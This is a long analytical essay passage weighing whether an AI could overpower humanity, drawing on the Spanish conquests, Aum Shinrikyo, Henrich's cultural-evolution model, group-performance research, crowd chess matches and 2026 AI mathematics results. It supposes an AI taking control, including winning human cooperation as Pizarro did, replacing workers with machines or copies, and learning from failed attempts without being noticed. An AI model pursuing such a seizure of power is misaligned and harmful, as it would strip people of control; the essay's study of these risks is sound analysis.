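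People often take part in killing even when they are free to refuse. The historian Christopher Browning describes how, before a massacre of Jews at Józefów, Poland, in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward at first, and the battalion shot roughly 1,500 people that day. Rulers who need many people to carry out killings have usually been able to find them, which is one reason the twentieth century had so many massacres. The need for cooperation restrains rulers more when people expect them to fail, or when an order breaks sharply with what people are used to.

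### The Spanish conquests

In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 soldiers captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru, although he had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Hernán Cortés had conquered the Aztec empire a decade earlier with a force that began at about 500 Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, uses these three cases in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

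Technology helped the Spaniards, but it did not make them invincible. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. In Mexico, many of them replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and protected them almost as well. Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times. Technology probably mattered most at Cajamarca, where the Spaniards used horses and steel in an enclosed square to ambush Atahualpa's lightly armed attendants, who had never faced a cavalry charge.

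Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. Kokotajlo estimates that they made up 98% of Cortés's army, so accounts that credit the victory to a few hundred Spaniards leave out most of the army. Many peoples hated the Aztecs and were looking for partners against them. In Peru, the Spaniards fought almost alone at Cajamarca, but several peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined them afterwards.

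Disease weakened both the Aztec and Inca empires. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before Cortés besieged it. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo's critics have argued that disease did more than technology or cunning to bring the empires down. Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean already lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese. But it may be one reason Cortés and Pizarro took whole empires while Afonso took ports.

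The conquerors also planned well. Pizarro could copy Cortés, who had taken the Aztec ruler hostage, whereas the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had no experience of Europeans and agreed to meet them. The Spaniards had more relevant experience, but there is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the Incas, and Pizarro couldn't read. Luck played a part too. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

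These explanations fit together because the Spaniards used their victory to take control of an existing organisation. A hundred and sixty-eight men could never have governed millions of people themselves. Atahualpa went on giving orders from captivity, his generals held back from attacking, and his subjects collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. After the conquests, the Spaniards left most local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

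The conquests therefore support part of what the critics say, because Pizarro and Cortés could have achieved little without large numbers of people. But they did not bring those people with them, and the people who helped them did not share their aims. Some wanted revenge on the Aztecs or the Incas, and others were following a chain of command that now had a Spaniard at the top. Anyone who argues that an AI's need for human cooperation would protect us has to explain why people would withhold it from an AI when so many gave it to Pizarro.

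### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is a better case for the critics. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected an apocalyptic war and wanted to bring it about. He recruited graduates in science and medicine from leading universities, and organised the group into "ministries" like those of a government.

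Aum's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, one of whom died in 2020, and injured thousands more. Its attack in the city of Matsumoto the year before had killed eight. The group also tried to use biological weapons but killed nobody with them. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack, and Japan later executed Asahara and 12 of his followers. The attacks fell far short of the mass killing that Asahara wanted.

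The people Asahara chose for Aum's attacks carried them out, so refusal did not stop the group. Its main weaknesses were its secrecy and its size. A secret programme can use only people the leader trusts, and it can't openly consult outside experts or learn from their criticism. Aum was also a small group acting against Japan, a country of 125 million people with hospitals, police and courts. In this case, large numbers and good organisation limited the harm, because Japan had more of both than Aum did.

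But Aum also failed partly because its members were not skilled enough. If more capable people in the same position would have killed more, the case supports the modest claim that intelligence adds to danger when harmful goals and access already exist. It is evidence against the stronger claim that clever people with money and bad intentions will succeed. We can't tell from a single case how much more ability Aum would have needed.

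### What can replace numbers?

A crew of twelve flew the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. The bomb killed at least 70,000 people by the end of the year. As Grace points out, making the bomb took the whole workforce of the Manhattan Project. The attack therefore still needed a great deal of labour, but most of it was done before the plane took off.

Refusing to take part can prevent harm only while the people refusing are still needed. In July 1945, about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first publishing terms of surrender and giving Japan a chance to accept them. By then, nobody needed their help. Unlike soldiers, who can still refuse to fire, engineers can't take back a weapon they have already built. Falk fears that a single homicidal leader could now unleash such a weapon.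 That leader would still need officers to pass on the order, but far fewer than an army needs.

Smallpox is a starker exception. It killed far more people in the Americas than Spanish soldiers did, mostly without anyone intending it. Because a virus multiplies as it spreads, the epidemics could kill millions without anyone being paid or ordered to spread them. Great harm therefore does not strictly require a large or organised group of people.

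Large-scale harm requires that something does the damage and that nobody stops it in time. For most of history, the only way to do deliberate damage on a large scale was to persuade, pay or force other people to do it, which limited what individuals could do. Weapons reduced the number of people needed at the moment of use, but many people had already worked to develop and make them. The conquerors of Peru were few, but they relied on the numbers and organisation of the people they had conquered.

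Large numbers of people therefore matter because they get work done, and how much they matter depends on what else can do it. The critics' argument works well for an AI that has to rely on people, as Yoon did. It would work less well for an AI that could replace human workers with machines or run as a very large number of copies, because such an AI would have fewer people to persuade.

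## Did humans overpower other animals through individual intelligence or shared culture?

Humans overpowered other animals mostly through shared culture, although it took an unusual kind of brain to build that culture. This matters because the gorilla argument assumes that humans dominate other animals by being more intelligent. If human power instead comes from cumulative culture, meaning the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, then a machine with a better mind but no culture might be no more dangerous than a brilliant person living alone. But today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of that culture.

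### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna are leading advocates of the cultural account. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), they argue that people are clever mainly because they learn from one another, within communities and across generations. They call such a network of learners a "collective brain". Many societies traditionally had number words only for one, two and three, but schoolchildren now use fractions and decimals to solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the smartest people in earlier societies. Useful ideas can also be very hard to discover. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia, so nearly everyone who has used one got the idea from somebody else.

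Even famous thinkers depended on ideas already in circulation. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Muthukrishna (2026) concludes in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business* that without Darwin, we would have learned about evolution from Wallace. Connections between people also seem to matter. Patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived, though railway companies may have favoured places that were already growing.

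Grace applies the same idea to power by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles to get water, with Bob, the average modern American. Without culture, she writes, a mind as good as ours achieves very little: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She adds that even within a rich society, intelligence makes surprisingly little difference to how people live. Someone twice as intelligent as everyone else could only buy more of what was already for sale, not phones or medicines that were twice as good.

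The timing also supports the cultural explanation. Fossils suggest that human brains stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, and they may have shrunk in the last 20,000. Farming is only about 12,000 years old. For more than nine-tenths of the time since their brains reached full size, people lived as hunter-gatherers and had no power to decide whether gorillas would survive as a species. The industrial revolution then transformed human power in a couple of centuries, far too fast for brain evolution to explain. Early humans were already more powerful than chimpanzees, since they had reached Tasmania by about 34,000 years ago while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But to live in so many different places they needed tools and survival skills, which are also part of culture.

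### How many people does it take to keep a skill alive?

Henrich (2004) turned part of this account into a mathematical model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose that everyone in a group learns to make fishing nets by copying the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than the expert, because copying is imperfect. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes as follows:

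change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- α (alpha) is how far the typical learner falls short of the expert. It is larger for skills that are harder to copy.
- β (beta) is how much learners' results vary. More variation gives a better chance that somebody will beat the expert.
- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- ε (epsilon) is a constant of about 0.577. It comes from the distribution that Henrich assumes for learners' results, in which a few unusually good results pull the average above the most common result.

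In a group of N people, the expert is on average β × ln N better than the average person. Someone who copies the expert is on average α − βε worse than the expert. The skill survives if the expert's lead is at least as large as the loss in copying, which happens when N is at least e^(α/β − ε).

If α is 7 and β is 1, the average learner ends up 6.42 points below the expert. In a group of 100, the expert is only 4.61 points above average, so the average falls by about 1.8 points each generation. In a group of 1,000, the expert is 6.91 points above average, so the average rises by about half a point. The smallest group that can maintain the skill is e^6.42, or about 616 people.

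| α/β (difficulty of copying) | Smallest group that keeps the skill | In a group of 4,000 | In a group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | improves | improves |
| 7 | 616 | improves | improves |
| 8 | 1,674 | improves | declines |
| 9 | 4,550 | declines | declines |

A group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 can therefore keep improving its simpler skills while losing a harder one. The logarithm also means that each extra learner helps less than the last, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 adds as much to each generation's progress as going from one million to two million. Making a skill easier to copy can do more than a large rise in population, since lowering α/β from 9 to 7 cuts the number of people needed to maintain it by 86%.

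### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians. He leaves out children and older people and assumes men and women learned different skills, which leaves about 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill.

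Archaeologists have found signs of a gradual loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had vanished from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model would predict if they were easier to copy.

Henrich argues that the Tasmanians would have found the missing tools useful. He compares them with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and ate similar food. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, sewn clothes and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

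Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute this history in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If that is right, the difficulty of copying can't explain why bone points disappeared. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. The Tasmanian case is therefore weak support for the model.

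### Do larger populations have better tools?

The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for the same effect among Pacific islanders in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They compared the fishing tools of ten island groups from around the time of early European contact. Islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. They scored a tool's complexity by counting its working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a baited crab trap scored 16, as Ridley explains in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*. Contact with other islands mattered too. Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 tools with an average of five parts. Remote Santa Cruz had nearly as many people but only 24 tools, with an average of four parts.

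Ten cases is a small sample, and other studies have often failed to find the effect. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two supported population size, and one of those was Kline and Boyd's. Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used census figures for peoples in close contact with their neighbours, whereas the theory is about how many people share knowledge. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact between groups, which they seldom can for the distant past.

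The effect may also depend on how people get their food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small societies that produced their own food and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. However, *Tool use as adaptation* found that among North American hunter-gatherers, the risk of going hungry predicted tools better than population size did.

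Vaesen and colleagues' other main objection is that people in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, whereas in the model everyone copies the most skilled person. If people copied only their parents, population size would make no difference. But Henrich's original paper shows that if people copy the most skilled person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast and the smallest group that can maintain a skill stays the same size.

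Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do better when they can learn from more teachers. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe one in which successive "generations" of participants learned to tie knots or edit images, some with access to more teachers than others. In the final generation, the worst performer with more teachers beat the best performer with fewer. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes in which designs improved over the generations when participants could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

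Population size is therefore linked to technology in some settings but not in others. This weakens Henrich's equation more than the wider cultural account, because hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that people invent most of their skills themselves. Researchers disagree about why some societies accumulate more skills than others, but Alice would be short of water on either view.

### What brains contributed

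Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain and live in different cultures, so comparing them can only show what culture adds. To see what the brain adds, we have to compare different brains in the same culture. A baby of Alice's brought up in Bob's home would presumably turn out much like Bob, but a chimpanzee brought up there would not learn to read, use a bank or phone a plumber.

Brains had to change before culture could build up. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding names three mental differences between humans and chimpanzees: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate well within their own groups. Chimpanzees may even have better working memory than humans. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that brains and culture drove each other's growth. As useful knowledge built up, people with larger brains could learn more of it and had more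 surviving children, and groups of such people could then keep more knowledge. On this view, our ancestors' brains gained about 56 billion neurons in two million years mostly for learning and teaching, rather than for solving problems individually.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none". That is hard to accept if intelligence includes the ability to learn, since humans are far better at learning from others. The gorilla argument therefore still holds if it is amended. Humans dominate gorillas because human minds can accumulate knowledge across generations, while gorilla minds can do so barely or not at all. To dominate us in the same way, AI systems would need a comparable advantage over people in accumulating knowledge.

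Vinding doubts that anyone could have such an advantage again. He describes language and cumulative technology as "zero-to-one" steps, from having none to having some. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas people already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a better mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Likewise, biologists could discover evolution only once. AI might extend human knowledge and technology a long way, but in Vinding's view it can't repeat those first steps.

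Vinding is probably right that this step can't happen twice, but one group can overpower another without it. The Incas had language, roads, armies and officials, and the Spaniards still conquered them. The Tasmanians had language and tools, yet British colonists took the island from them within a few decades of settling there in 1803. Differences in degree were enough in both cases. Vinding's argument works better against the idea that a single machine could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, because the colonists also had a whole society supporting them. He says his essay is not a case for complacency about AI.

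### What an AI inherits

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast collection of books and web pages. Muthukrishna calls these models the most powerful tools ever built for accessing the collective brain's stored knowledge. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would be in Alice's position, but a language model is more like Bob from its first day of use.

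A single model has one advantage over Bob because it can study both surgery and contract law, and so can notice connections that no one person could. People specialise because no one can learn everything humanity knows, so a surgeon who needs a contract has to find a lawyer. Henrich and Muthukrishna think communities began dividing up knowledge this way partly because brains had stopped growing while the stock of useful knowledge kept growing. Some people object that a model like this only recombines existing ideas, but Muthukrishna replies that human inventors do the same.

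An AI would also avoid the loss of skills in Henrich's model. Software copies exactly, so both α and β are zero. A trained model's skills last as long as somebody keeps the file, even if N is 1. But with β at zero, copying never produces an improvement, so to get better the system has to try new things and find out which work.

*Limits to Learning* relies on this need for trial and error. It compares a language model's training to human imitation, and argues that once there is nothing left to imitate, progress depends on slow real-world experiments that often fail. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could play unlimited games against itself. Nobody can practise taking over the world that way, so according to the essay, an AI that tried it without relevant experience would almost certainly fail at first, and people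 would notice.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could succeed at its first attempt at something nobody has ever done. It is a weaker reason where there are precedents. Pizarro succeeded partly because he could copy Cortés, and an AI can read about both of them and about many coups. But the people who would have to resist an AI can read the same histories, whereas Atahualpa had no experience of Europeans. An AI could also learn a lot from failures that don't look like takeover attempts, such as a business negotiation that went badly.

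### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of human culture is unwritten. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe tacit knowledge, which people can't put in a manual and have to learn through practice or from experts. Because of it, a country usually can't start a new industry unless it already has related ones. Many European explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt the local animals and make suitable clothing. Grace writes that a factory contains the work of the people who designed it, and that even its owner may not be able to explain all of it.

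An AI that learned only from text would therefore know less than its reading suggests. This gap probably matters most for physical work, such as running a chemical plant, and least for writing or coding. It would matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to do without people, because it would lack the skills to keep its power stations running. But apprentices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, and Grace expects that AI systems could too if people gave them the same opportunities.

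### Does the cultural account lower the risk?

It lowers the risk from one kind of system, a machine that works alone and is somewhat more intelligent than a person. Such a machine is unlikely to quickly produce weapons far beyond those of the surrounding society, as the size of the Manhattan Project suggests. Grace allows an exception for work that depends entirely on the few best people. If society can solve only the math problems that its best mathematicians can solve, an AI slightly better than the best of them would surpass society as a whole.

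For AI systems in general, though, the cultural account mostly changes where the risk comes from. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at using shared knowledge and working together, and says this may make them even better placed to compete with people than the usual story about individual intelligence suggests. The danger would then depend less on how clever a single system is than on how much the systems have learned, how well they work together and what people allow them to do.

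It would also depend on whether people could share in what the systems discovered. Grace thinks an AI would have no more reason than a household does to build up a private stock of knowledge, because both would normally sell their work to others. But chimpanzees lack human knowledge because they couldn't learn it, not because people decided to keep it from them. If AI systems made discoveries faster than people could study them, only the systems could use that knowledge, even if they published everything. Vinding expects people to understand such systems in general terms, because humans can reason about minds and economies in the abstract. That general understanding would not much help an engineer who had a week to decide whether an AI's reactor design was safe.

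## Can one more intelligent mind outdo a larger number of minds?

One more intelligent mind can sometimes outdo a larger number of minds, depending on how the task combines people's efforts. If we need a theorem proved and only one mathematician can prove it, that mathematician is more useful than thousands of others. But a few hundred schoolchildren would finish marking a million arithmetic tests sooner than the same mathematician working alone.

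In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the result depends on the members. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes the three classes that psychologists have studied most.

| Class of task | What decides the result | Example | Effect of adding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of everyone's efforts | Pulling a heavy weight | Twice as many equally strong people can pull twice as much |
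| Disjunctive | The best member's answer | Solving a puzzle | Helps, but less with each person added |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing a mountain on one rope | Makes failure more likely |

Large projects usually contain all three. Building a bridge, for example, requires one sound design, many hours of labour, and main cables that are all well made.

### When only the best answer counts

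In a disjunctive task, extra people help only by making it more likely that somebody in the group is good enough. If each person has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With 20 people, adding another makes almost no difference.

Ability works in a similar way. Suppose people's ability at some task follows a normal curve, the bell shape that IQ scores have by design. The table shows how good the best person in a randomly chosen group will be, on average.

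| Size of group | Best member, in standard deviations above the population average | The same on the IQ scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |

Increasing a group from a thousand people to a million improves its best member by only 1.6 standard deviations. We would need about 200,000 times the world's present population to expect one person 8 standard deviations above average. A machine at that level would therefore beat any realistic number of people working separately on a task of this kind.

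The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Henrich's model of net-makers assumes a distribution in which exceptionally good results are more common. The best of a thousand people on that curve would be 5.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million would be 10.8. Nobody knows which curve better describes the ability to invent a weapon or plan a coup.

A larger group also has more chances to get lucky. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an answer, and their attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find it, so they would do better than one brilliant person with a 50% chance. But if none of them is capable of solving the problem, adding a million more people like them won't help.

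A group also has to recognise the right answer when one of its members finds it, while a mind working alone doesn't have to persuade anyone else. In a 1954 experiment that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner worked on a problem together. Crews failed to adopt the solution one time in ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and a third of the time when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

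### When efforts add up

Grace's argument from the Manhattan Project is about work in which people's contributions add up. She notes that von Neumann joining the project "did not reduce it to an afternoon", and writes that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Suppose the project took 100,000 people three years, and that one scientist did as much as a hundred ordinary workers. If all the work added up, that scientist would have shortened the project by about a day.

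But the workers' contributions didn't simply add up, because the number of workers needed depended on what the scientists knew. Most of the workers built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and nobody could have replaced them by thinking harder. Still, the project paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody could be sure which would work, and a mind that knew the answer could have saved the labour spent on the others. Grace herself thinks it plausible that without certain people, probably managers more than scientists, the project would have taken twice as many years of work. If so, those people together saved as much labour as the whole project used.

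Grace's argument is therefore strong against a single machine that has to do or pay for a lot of physical work. It is weaker where good decisions can reduce that work, and it doesn't apply if the machine's developers can afford to run enough copies to form a large workforce.

### When one failure is enough

A larger group can be at a disadvantage in a conjunctive task, which succeeds only if every member does their part. If each of a company's 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of opening a malicious email attachment, the chance that at least one opens it is over 99.99%. The attacker needs only one method that works, so the company's defence depends on its least careful employee.

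Hiring another thousand equally careless employees would make the company easier to attack. It could still benefit from its size by dividing up the work, for instance by having a few experts filter everyone's email. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck make the same point about climbers, who can send the strongest ahead to fix ropes for the rest.

### How well do real groups perform?

Steiner's classes describe what a group could achieve. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), he complained that researchers often confused this potential with what groups actually achieve, which is usually less. People pulling a rope don't all pull at the same moment, and some slack off when nobody can tell how hard they are trying. Only one person can speak at a time in a brainstorming meeting, and in experiments such meetings nearly always produced fewer ideas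 than the same number of people working in separate rooms.

Groups still tend to do better than a typical individual. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists several experiments. In one from 1932, groups of four solved logic puzzles much more often than individuals did, partly because members caught each other's mistakes. In another, from 1938, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study of twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

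Most of these experiments compared groups with people of about the same average ability. To find out whether a group can beat someone more able, we have to compare it with its own best member. Almaatouq, Alsobay and Yin (2021) did this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* and found that groups were more efficient than their most efficient member on complex tasks but not on simple ones. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that groups of AI systems don't always even match their best member.

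The best-known research on the subject suggests that a group's ability has little to do with how intelligent its members are. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the differences between groups. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, meaning a group's problem-solving ability as distinct from that of its members.

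The factor correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking. In the first of two studies, the factor also predicted how well a group later played draughts against a computer.

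Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had succeeded, while every attempt by independent teams had failed partly or completely. One independent team, Bates and Gupta, concluded that members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Both individual and collective intelligence predicted the students' marks for group assignments.

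Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their result is weak evidence about a superintelligence. They assigned people to groups at random, which makes the groups' average IQs more alike than individual IQs are. If the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points among individuals, it is only about 9 among the averages of random groups of three. Within such a narrow range, how a group converses can easily matter more than how intelligent its members are. A much larger gap in ability can outweigh good conversation, as it does when a computer beats a chess club whose members all contribute.

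### One champion against a crowd

A 1999 chess game tested one mind against many directly. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played online against a "World Team" that anyone could join by voting on its moves. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, gave the team 24 hours to choose each move and played whichever got the most votes. Four teenage chess experts published recommendations. More than 58,000 people voted over four months, and on move 62 a narrow majority voted to resign.

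The World Team had played much better than most of its members could have. A commenter on Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, an essay about the game, explains how this can happen. In the commenter's example, there are 30 legal moves, half the voters pick one at random, and the rest divide evenly between two moves that experts recommend. Each recommended move gets at least 25% of the vote and each of the others gets less than 2%, so uninformed votes don't decide the result as long as they are scattered.

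A small number of people did most of the World team's thinking. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that at least 90% of voters saw only the four experts' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged on the game's bulletin board. One of the experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered the best ideas into a public tree of possible moves and replies. The team played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50. Kasparov, who could read much of the team's discussion, said he had put more energy into this game than into any other.

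The team began to lose when its coordination broke down. On move 51, an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some voters claimed to have stuffed the ballot. On move 52, two of the other experts disagreed with Krush, and the team chose their move, which was weaker than hers. Two moves later, the position was theoretically lost. Chess is conjunctive, meaning that a single bad move can lose a game that a team has otherwise played well.

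A crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people forced a draw on move 32 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. They played a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so memorised openings are of little use, and each side had 24 hours per move. According to Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025; a lakh is 100,000), people had predicted an easy win for Carlsen, and Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 the year before.

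The crowd had nearly given away a piece on move five, when 35% voted for a move that would have lost it. A better move won by only 700 votes, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd again had expert help, this time from five coaches.

These matches suggest that a well-organised crowd can come close to a champion who is somewhat better than its best members, but they don't show that numbers can make up for a large difference in ability. One of Nielsen's commenters puts Kasparov only about 150 rating points above the strongest player known to have helped the World Team. In 1999 both sides also used chess programs, and a day for each move took away much of a champion's usual advantage in calculating quickly.

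### How much better than people can a machine be?

A machine can vastly outdo people only at tasks with enough headroom, meaning room to improve on the best human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. Grace adds that forks are probably about 95% as good as they could be, so a superintelligent fork designer could contribute little. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she doesn't think this is obvious.

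Vinding argues that, if chess is a guide, there may be less room for improvement beyond the best humans than people imagine. The highest rating any human has reached is Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. That puts the best human about 700 points below perfection and about 2,500 points above a beginner.

A gap of 700 points is still enormous in practice. The Elo system converts a difference in ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

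weaker player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A rating gap of 100 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 36%, a gap of 400 gives 9%, and a gap of 700 gives about 1.7%. With a 700-point gap, Carlsen could expect three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games against a perfect player, which is about how a strong club player would do against him.

Chess programs seem to have reached this level already. The strongest are rated at around 3600 or higher, although they earn these ratings by playing one another, so the ratings are only roughly comparable with Carlsen's. Either the programs are close to perfect or the estimated ceiling was too low. Either way, Vinding's figures show that a machine can have little room left to improve its rating and still beat the best human nearly every time.

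Success in a contest depends on how large a lead one side has over the other. An AI lawyer might win every case against human lawyers, but Grace points out that if both sides had AI lawyers, each side might win about as often as before.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a machine can outdo a whole profession, because generations of very able people have tried to solve them. They also avoid the gunner's difficulty, since mathematicians can check a proof no matter who found it.

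In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Two months later, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). AI solved all three problems before any mathematician did, though thousands had been free to try.

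However, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. We can't tell from this result how much of the agents' success came from their ability and how much from their numbers. They may also have started from a human idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

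In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a stronger result, that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI to find the proof, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). This fits another of Grace's arguments, that we should compare an AI with people who have AI tools of their own, since people's abilities improve as their tools do. A machine that could outdo every unaided mathematician might have a much smaller lead over mathematicians who use similar machines. How long people would keep contributing to such a partnership is an open question, and in chess a human adviser is now little help to a top program.

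Other famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open in late November. This doesn't tell us much about headroom, because nobody knows how hard they are.

### Where more intelligence helps less

Some things are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Grace therefore expects that AI will not be able to predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

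Missing information is a separate obstacle. The best poker player can't deduce the next card in a well-shuffled deck, and the Manhattan Project's physicists had to measure how readily neutrons split uranium. A more intelligent mind might choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for the results.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that real situations involve so many interacting variables that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome. This rules out a perfect planner, but a machine doesn't have to be perfect to beat people. Chess programs beat the best human players even though no computer can examine every possible game.

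Taking power by force depends heavily on facts that are hard to learn. The Soviet plotters of 1991 needed to know whether their soldiers would storm the parliament, and many of the soldiers may not have decided yet. A more intelligent plotter could have questioned more officers or prepared for a refusal, but could not have been sure what the soldiers would do.

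## How many copies of an AI could run, and how fast could they work?

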